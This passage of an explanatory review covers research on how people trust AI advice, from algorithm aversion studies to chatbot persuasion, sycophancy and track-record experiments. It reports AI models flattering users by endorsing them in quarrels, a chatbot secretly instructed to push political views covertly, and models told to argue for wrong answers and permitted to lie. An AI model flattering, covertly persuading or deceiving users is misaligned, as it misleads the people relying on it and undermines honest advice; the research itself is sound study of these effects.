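In both countries, respondents who trusted other people more also trusted AI slightly more, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.31. The ratings therefore give little support to the idea that people turn to AI because they have lost trust in each other.

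### Using a source one trusts less

People may avoid asking the adviser they trust most. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science, each lasting 60 to 75 minutes. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering, some of which were wrong, and talked through their choices. They trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI because these people knew the subject and had taught it before. But the students avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance.

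The students described AI as prone to inventing facts and bad at mathematics, yet they used it heavily. One student explained, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me", and added that they probably used it too much. Another said that nobody else was available at two in the morning. Pal and colleagues concluded that the students' trust in a source depended on how competent they thought it was, while their use of it depended on access and the social risk of asking.

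Pal and colleagues studied only eight students, recruited through class forums and personal referrals, so we can't infer how common this pattern is. The researchers also had only the students' own accounts of how much they used AI. They count going to a chatbot for help as reliance, but a student who asks a chatbot and then checks its answer elsewhere has not necessarily acted on that answer.

A larger survey suggests that some of the same motives matter outside universities. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for Pew in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of all adults, 28% cited speed, 22% said chatbots were free or cheap, and 18%, about half of these users, wanted privacy for information they were uncomfortable talking about. Pasquini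 and colleagues had found earlier that Americans without health insurance were more likely to get health information from chatbots, even after accounting for age and income. Some of them may have no other source of advice.

### How the questions change the answers

Pew's figures on health depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2025, about 40% of adults said they got health information from chatbots at least rarely. In February 2026, 20% said they used them "to get medical advice". In June, 34% chose at least one of the eight reasons. Chatbot use was growing, so the drop from 40% to 20% almost certainly reflects the change in wording, since people may not think of looking up a side effect as getting medical advice.

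The order of the questions matters too. The University of Exeter's announcement *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes an experiment by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues with 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants judged how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI made the decision, and if human recruiters did. A random half judged AI first, and the other half judged the recruiters first. People who had just thought about human bias found AI less problematic, and people who had just thought about AI judged the recruiters more harshly, so the comparison favoured AI in both orders. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so the shifts may be small.

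The AI was the same for both groups, so its trustworthiness cannot have caused the difference in opinion. Participants had to estimate how likely AI was to discriminate, and the prejudices of human recruiters have no bearing on that. Those prejudices do matter when choosing between AI and a human recruiter. Thinking about them could then justify a more favourable view of AI, by correcting people who had been comparing it with an imaginary recruiter who is perfectly fair. Stoeckel warned that people who want the public to accept AI could dwell on human failings instead of demonstrating that a particular system is fair.

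Researchers often randomise the order of their questions, as Zhang and colleagues did with their questionnaires. Randomising stops one order from dominating the results, but the average still includes later answers that people gave with the comparison in mind. A cleaner method is to use only each person's first answer, so that one group judges AI and another judges people.

### Whether the advice was right

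Surveys that repeat the same question are good for tracking attitudes over time and comparing groups, but they are much less informative about whether people follow wrong advice. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and only 5% disagreed. But a clear, reassuring diagnosis can seem helpful to someone who never learns that it was wrong. Pasquini and colleagues found that half of Americans said it was at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information was accurate.

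Low ratings are no easier to interpret. A person who calls chatbots "somewhat accurate" may check every answer, or may act on all of them because she has no time to check. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and what she did after reading them.

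## When the same advice comes from a person or an AI

An experimenter can give two groups the same advice, tell one group it came from a person and the other it came from a machine, and compare how they use it. She can also pass an AI off as a person, as Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot did in their work on biased advice, or let people choose between a real person and a real machine whose accuracy she has measured. The two papers that framed the debate predate today's chatbots and seem to contradict each other.

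### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model, which is a formula fitted to past data. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how that student had ranked among classmates. Some participants first made forecasts for 15 students and learned how accurate they had been. Others saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

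Betting on the model would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had no practice, 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts, and 2.63 among those who had also made their own. People's confidence in their own forecasts barely differed between the groups, although they made larger errors than the model.

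The pattern was the same when participants predicted how US states ranked in airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when the human forecaster was somebody else, so participants were not just defending their own judgement. Across the five studies, 741 people saw how both the model and the human performed, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even those 610 bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study chance could explain the difference.

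Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Some of that loss was justified. In the largest study, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The actual figures were 6 and 2. Participants who had seen how both performed expected 16 from the model and 9 from themselves. Both expectations were about half as high, so on this measure people learned roughly as much from their own errors as from the model's.

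Most participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right still bet on it, including 63% of those who had not seen it perform and 55% of those who had. Participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may be one reason some preferred people. But nobody got any feedback during the paid forecasts, so people had little chance to improve.

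### The same number under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) kept the advice constant and changed only its label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then all received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below his actual weight, and guessed again. Half read that this was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

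Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 0.30 when they thought people had. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have raised the guess by 9 pounds if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, but by only 6 if they thought it came from people. Two further experiments gave similar results, even for romance, where participants predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another.

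| Task | Participants | Weight of "algorithm" advice | Weight of "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's position in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers the materials for the romance experiment and offered a prize for predicting the outcome. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

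Algorithm appreciation can occur without overreliance. These participants relied on the algorithm more than on the person, but still too little. In a follow-up with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm combined the estimates of 314 people. The ideal weights were therefore about 0.5 for the person's advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they underused both, especially the algorithm's.

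Logg and colleagues asked 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals largely ignored the advice they were given, whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an algorithm. When it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

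The two papers are compatible because Logg's participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was. Dietvorst's participants had also preferred the model, or been indifferent, until they saw its results. It also matters whose judgement the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% bet on the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was themselves. Apparent distrust of an algorithm may therefore partly be confidence in one's own judgement.

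People may also have taken the word "algorithm" as a sign that the advice was good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from judge-adviser experiments. Of the characteristics examined, only information suggesting that the advice was good independently predicted how much weight people gave it.

### Capability and personal treatment

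Studies on whether people prefer humans or AI have found results in both directions. In the meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if they think AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require personal treatment.

They measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A positive value means people responded more favourably to AI. The value was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. If responses follow a bell curve, about 61% of responses to AI were more favourable than the average response to a human where both conditions held, compared with about 31% elsewhere.

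According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales. They tend to prefer a human for diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI has proved at least as good at it, because they want a doctor to treat them as individuals. A question about a notice period is impersonal, so our office manager will probably prefer the chatbot if she thinks it knows more about contracts than her colleague does.

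The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* gives results for each combination with eight outliers removed. The last column shows the range in which a new study's result should fall 80% of the time.

| AI more capable? | Personal treatment needed? | Average *d* | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
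| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the ranges are wide, so a new study could easily find that people prefer a human even for an impersonal task at which AI seems more capable. The researchers also couldn't ask the original participants what they had thought, so they had coders rate each task instead. If a participant disagreed with the coders about what AI could do, the analysis would put that person's response in the wrong category, where it could wrongly count for or against the theory.

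MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) says the theory reconciles the papers on aversion and appreciation. The theory explains why preferences differ between tasks. But Dietvorst's participants changed their minds about the same model on the same task, which a single rating for each task cannot capture. The theory can explain this if seeing errors made the model seem less capable, which is roughly what Dietvorst and colleagues already said.

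Two other meta-analyses found a small overall preference for humans. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found an average *d* of −0.15. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, found an average of −0.21 from 440 results on consumers. These averages depend heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. With more studies of medical diagnosis and fewer of sales forecasting, they would show a stronger preference for humans. The meta-analyses also draw on overlapping research, so they don't independently confirm each other.

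Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. One possible reason is that the two teams selected different studies, and a robot waiter may have little in common with a robot surgeon.

Li and colleagues also found that people were more willing to accept AI that gave advice than AI that carried out the task itself, by about a third of a standard deviation. Acceptance was almost half a standard deviation higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans, but whether its output was reliable made no detectable difference. These comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways, so they can't establish causes. If the reliability result is right, it is worrying, because warranted trust has to respond to how good a system really is.

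### Rating advice and acting on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis by Manhui Jin, Zhiyong Yang and colleagues, which found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to choose whether to accept a recommendation. "Bystanders", who only evaluated what a human or an AI had produced, showed no significant preference. For example, people may rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human, yet be less willing to adopt it.

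The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance. This could explain why someone who approves of AI medical advice in a survey might still want a doctor when ill. Li and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between attitudes (*d* = −0.12) and behaviour (−0.17). Their distinction is not quite the same as Jin's, since someone facing a decision can also report an attitude, but the gap between judging and acting may be smaller than Jin's result suggests.

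People can also prefer human advice without disliking AI. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* reports an experiment with persuasive writing by human experts and by ChatGPT. Telling participants that a human expert had written a text raised their opinion of it, while telling them that AI was involved did not lower it. Comparing only a "human" label with an "AI" label would not reveal this, because there would be no unlabelled text for comparison.

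### Less aversion is not always better

Researchers have tested many ways to reduce people's reluctance to use AI. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experimental studies and found that these interventions reduced algorithm aversion by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting worked best, with a reduction of 0.55 standard deviations. Promising examples included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

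These methods help if the algorithm is better than the person. But describing a task as objective doesn't make the algorithm more accurate, and would presumably make people more willing to rely on a bad algorithm too. A drop in aversion therefore doesn't prove that people's trust is better calibrated.

In *Examining Human Reliance on Artificial Intelligence in Decision Making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Participants received guidance that supposedly came from either humans or AI and was correct only half the time. People with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the two kinds of face apart when the guidance was attributed to AI, but not when it was attributed to humans.

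Following useless guidance makes even a person with some skill less accurate. Someone who is right about 60% of faces would fall to 55% if she followed a coin flip on half of them. With guidance that was right 90% of the time, the same enthusiasm could have made participants more accurate. Pearson and colleagues measured participants' attitudes but did not change them, so something else about the enthusiasts, such as less experience with synthetic images, might explain their poorer judgement.

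### What children make of machines

Adults have some idea of how often computers fail, but children may not. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) reviews studies in which children tended to think that artificial agents did not make errors, and preferred their guidance to a human's even when the two were equally competent. But it also cites experiments in which young children favoured an inaccurate human over a robot. Differences in the children's ages and in the machines may explain some of the disagreement between these findings, and the evidence does not support a general claim that children trust machines too much or too little.

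As children get older, they seem more likely to trust voice assistants for facts and people for personal information, much as the theory of personal treatment would predict for adults. But their preferences were unrelated to how knowledgeable they thought each source was, which suggests that habit or a sense of what each source is for may matter more than a judgement of accuracy.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas found a similar division among 55 Colombian undergraduates, who chose a guide for each of 30 situations. The students chose an adult 35% of the time, an AI chatbot 28%, and a peer, priest or voice assistant the rest of the time. They mostly chose chatbots for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted people less were more likely to choose AI, which the researchers interpret as trust moving from humans to machines.

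That seems to conflict with the survey of Chinese and American adults, in which people who trusted others more also trusted AI slightly more. The difference may arise because the students had to pick one guide, so anyone who ruled out priests, peers and adults had only the chatbot and the voice assistant left. Those students could choose AI more often than their classmates without trusting it more.

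### When an AI weighs human advice

AI systems now receive advice from people too. In *Human aversion*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, combine two predictions into one, with each source labelled as human, labelled as machine learning or left unlabelled. The "human" label reduced a prediction's weight from a baseline of about 60% by 1.5 percentage points when both sources made large errors, and by 1.2 when both made small ones. The "machine learning" label had no detectable effect. The model penalised human and machine errors about equally. For each extra unit of error in the previous round, the weight fell by 0.29 points for a human source and 0.30 for a machine, although the paper concludes that the model penalised human errors more severely. The model's overall discount for human advice was small, and newer models may not show it.

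### Hypothetical choices and older machines

Most of the evidence on people's preferences comes from participants who had little at stake. Li and colleagues classed 280 of their 287 results as hypothetical and only 7 as coming from real-world settings, and only a quarter of the results involved any payment beyond the fee for taking part. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so the average effect may exaggerate how much people's preferences matter in daily life. Irlenbusch notes that field experiments are better evidence of natural behaviour, but their results can depend on the organisation or platform.

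The AI systems in these studies were also much weaker than today's. The newest studies in the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues date from 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Participants responded to statistical models, simple robots and descriptions of imaginary software. If people now think AI is more capable, the theory predicts that they will prefer it for a wider range of impersonal tasks. They might also come to see chatbots that adapt to their users as suitable for personal tasks. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to AI had shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years they covered, which fits this prediction, though people may just have got used to AI.

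Finally, most of these experiments measured first impressions. Participants judged an unfamiliar adviser once or saw a short run of its forecasts. Someone who has asked both a colleague and a chatbot hundreds of questions, and found out which answers were right, has much more to judge them by than a label.

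## Persuasion and misinformation in conversation with an AI

In most of the experiments on labels, participants received a number or a short recommendation and could not question it, whereas a chatbot's user can. If the office manager says she doubts the answer "thirty days", the chatbot may explain how notice periods usually work, address her particular worry, or change its answer to suit her. Such replies could help her find the mistake or talk her out of a justified doubt.

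Conversation therefore adds four things to advice alone: a friendly, fluent manner, a large amount of apparent evidence, agreement with the user, and replies fitted to what she has just said. Researchers have separated the effects of the first three fairly well, but that of the last much less so.

### A friendlier way of being wrong

In Liao and Sundar (2026), *Chat but Verify*, participants found false health information more credible when it came from a more conversational AI. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent one question from a prepared set to either a highly conversational version or a less conversational one, and got an answer containing false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to Penn State's account of the study (McVerry,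 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The effect on trust is more certain than this explanation. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, they instead credited social presence, the sense of being with another person.

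The experiment also tested ways to restore some doubt. Participants saw either no verification tool, an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a button they had to click to check the answer before going on, or an optional version of that button. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. Some of them probably did so because they were already suspicious, so the optional button may have lowered trust less than it appears to have.

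Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A button that also made people doubt correct answers would have scored just as well.

Yazan (2026) let people check a chatbot's answers by searching the web or asking another chatbot. They still relied on wrong answers, and a warm manner made them agree more with the chatbot when it was wrong. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer. Some people checked whatever they read, while others trusted the chatbot by default.

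### More claims than a person can type

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to change their minds, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

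The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
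|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

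The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, although they found it more human.

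This restriction cut length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. The number of claims is the most likely candidate. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much opinions changed, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

Persuasion did not always reduce accuracy. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. But an earlier paper by much the same team, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer or campaign that optimises a chatbot only for persuasion may therefore unintentionally make it produce more falsehoods.

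In the 2026 experiments, participants' own judgment gave them little protection against inaccurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of their £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Effects on policy opinions had also mostly faded five to ten months after the conversations, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically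 undetectable 0.4.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

Policy questions have no agreed right answer, so these results cannot show how often people end up wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. Each of the ten questions had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for correct ones. In a live chat, a partner argued for one of the answers, and the researchers chose at random whether it was the right one or the wrong one. The partner was either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

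| | AI persuader | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Effect of right arguments on accuracy (points) | +12.2 | +7.8 |
| Effect of wrong arguments on accuracy (points) | −15.1 | −7.8 |

The effects on accuracy are relative to people who took the quiz alone, who got 70.2% right. The AI was more persuasive than human persuaders when arguing for either right or wrong answers. An adviser's truth advantage is how much more often it persuades when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. The AI's lead over humans was larger for wrong answers, so its truth advantage was smaller, at 43 points compared with 50 for human persuaders.

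Whether such a partner helps depends on how often it is right. If it argues for the right answer a share *p* of the time, and its pull stays the same, quiz takers break even when:

12.2 × *p* = 15.1 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.55

They would gain from an AI that argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the human persuaders. A chatbot designed to be helpful should easily exceed 55% on trivia, though perhaps not on obscure or misleading questions.

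The AI's persuasive advantage over people also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point with each question, mostly because quiz takers became more resistant when the AI argued for wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an experiment in which people could learn an adviser's record, also found AI more persuasive overall. AI succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 65% for people.

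In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than people when arguing for right answers, but quiz takers followed it more often when it argued for wrong ones (34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for people). The human figures came from the earlier experiment, so differences between the two groups of quiz takers may have affected the comparison.

Why the models did better is unclear. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete conviction, such as "totally", and that their use was associated with greater persuasion. This would fit the argument that people learn most readily from confident sources. But in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its persuasive advantage. Confident wording may matter more in a short chat about a quiz question than in 15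 minutes of detailed argument.

### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot can also mislead someone without changing her mind, through sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models for sycophancy on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

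Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test the effects of such agreement. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that the researchers had set to do one or the other.

| Approving reply, compared with critical reply | Change |
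|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser | 6–9% higher |
| Willingness to return with similar questions | 13% higher |
| Feeling of having been in the right | 25–62% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10–28% lower |

The figures for trust and willingness to return come from the first imagined-quarrel experiment and the live conversations. The effects on judgement were smallest in the live conversations, where participants could draw on their own memories of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues also had participants write to the other person in the quarrel. After a critical reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

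The reply's content mattered much more than its style or supposed source. A warm, human-like style had made false health claims more believable in Liao and Sundar's experiment, but here it had no detectable effect on whether participants felt in the right or wanted to make amends. Participants trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when told that a person, rather than an AI, had written it, though approval swayed them about equally under either label.

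The extra trust was unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, at least in the imagined quarrels. Participants trusted the approving adviser more even though it was the one that contradicted the forum's verdict, and some described it as "objective" or "fair". Developers who train models on users' ratings may accidentally reward this kind of approval.

The comparison included only approval and disapproval, with no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. It is also harder to say that judgement got worse in the live conversations, because nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct.

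### When the user did not ask for an argument

These experiments put people into the conversation that the researchers wanted to study. In daily life, a chatbot instructed to spread an opinion has to wait for a suitable topic or risk annoying its user. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive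 conversation about the policy.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everybody $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. For that question alone, the 1-point estimate is indistinguishable from zero.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Even among people who received the argument because of the secret instructions, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot's remarks on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared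 with 212 in the open conversation, which fits the finding that volume matters.

Timing explains part of the gap between the two methods. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many users had last seen a covert argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. This figure is less reliable because users' own behaviour determined who was in that group.

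Users in the covert persuasion group also thought the chatbot was slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their result is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift its users' politics through passing remarks, at least over eight weeks and with instructions this restrained. It is much less reassuring about ordinary errors, because someone who asks whether ginger treats cancer has raised the subject herself, wants an answer and will read all of it. People who ask a chatbot to judge a quarrel also raise the topic themselves, which gives the chatbot an opening to flatter them.

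### Talking people out of false beliefs

Chatbots can use the same abilities to correct people. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, then had GPT-4 argue against their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Later trials support the result. Velez and colleagues cite a November 2026 review of nine trials, in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. One replication found a reduction even when participants thought they were talking to a person.

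In these conversations, the AI answered each believer's own reasons but also supplied a great deal of evidence, so the evidence rather than the tailoring may have changed people's minds. The slowed-down AI in Hackenburg's experiments could still respond to whatever its partner wrote, and it did no better than debaters, who could do the same. Velez and colleagues describe the effects of political microtargeting, which fits messages to what a campaign knows about each recipient, as modest. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers would have to compare a conversation with a fixed text containing the same facts.

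Correcting someone's belief doesn't necessarily teach them to spot other falsehoods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI improved their judgements by 21% on average during the sessions. By the fourth week, their performance on new items without the AI had fallen by 15.3%. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people may come to depend on the AI's judgement instead of improving their own.

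Another paper led by Costello, published in 2026 and cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. A long, fluent reply full of specific claims can persuade someone to adopt or abandon a false belief, and the participants in these experiments were poor at telling which claims were accurate.

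## Whether people learn from an AI's track record

Someone who talks to an AI once has little to judge it by except that conversation. A regular user also has its track record, meaning the past answers she knows were right or wrong. The office manager found out that "thirty days" was wrong when the firm had to pay for another year. Most wrong answers don't lead to a bill that exposes them, and mistakes she never discovers can't make her more careful.

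In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Cameron Jones and four colleagues gave people an adviser whose track record the researchers had fixed in advance. An outside source then told some participants whether the advice had been correct (ground-truth feedback), and these participants relied less on an adviser that had kept misleading them. Participants who didn't get this feedback relied on the misleading adviser as much as on one that had always been right.

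### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each had two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when a person in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the pool. It goes down, because a rock in a canoe displaces its own weight in water, while a sunken rock displaces only its own volume. In a preliminary test, 19% of people got this right. The average across all the questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

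Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor", spending up to five minutes on each question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers assigned it an answer to each question, told it to persuade the participant of that answer, and allowed it to lie.

The first four conversations established the adviser's record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a "mixed" one in two and an "unhelpful" one in none. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and Jones and colleagues measured how many participants switched to the adviser's answer.

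Some of them would have switched anyway, because they had been close to guessing. The researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is a participant's confidence in the original answer. Someone who is 20% confident would switch 40% of the time without any persuasion, and someone who is 95% confident would switch 2.5% of the time.

The experiments are a poor guide to how often people accept false claims in daily life, because ordinary chatbots usually make mistakes without being told to mislead anyone, and participants here earned nothing for correct answers. The experiments are better evidence about the effects of a good or bad record, because the adviser had the same instructions whatever its record.

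### What feedback changed

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates learned the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 did the same task without learning any of the answers.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Followed in the last one, with feedback | Followed in the last one, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 95% | 90% |
| Two right, two wrong | 80% | 88% |
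| Four wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, participants followed the helpful adviser much more often than the unhelpful one. The mixed adviser came in between, but its differences from the other two could be due to chance. Participants were already learning during the first four conversations. Among those who disagreed with the unhelpful adviser, the share who switched to its answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The figure for the last conversation, 61%, is higher because participants were unsure about that question, with an average confidence of 21%.

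61% followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the adviser's arguments account for only part of this. There were only two possible answers, so participants who were certain that the adviser was always wrong could have chosen the opposite of its answer, but few seem to have done so.

A good record can also make a false claim more believable. When the last answer was false, the helpful adviser persuaded 96% of participants and the mixed one persuaded 71%. Overall, 51% of participants were right before their last conversation and 47% were right after it. The researchers had made the adviser right only half the time on the last question, whatever its record. An adviser that has been right before is normally more likely to be right again, so following it would usually improve people's answers.

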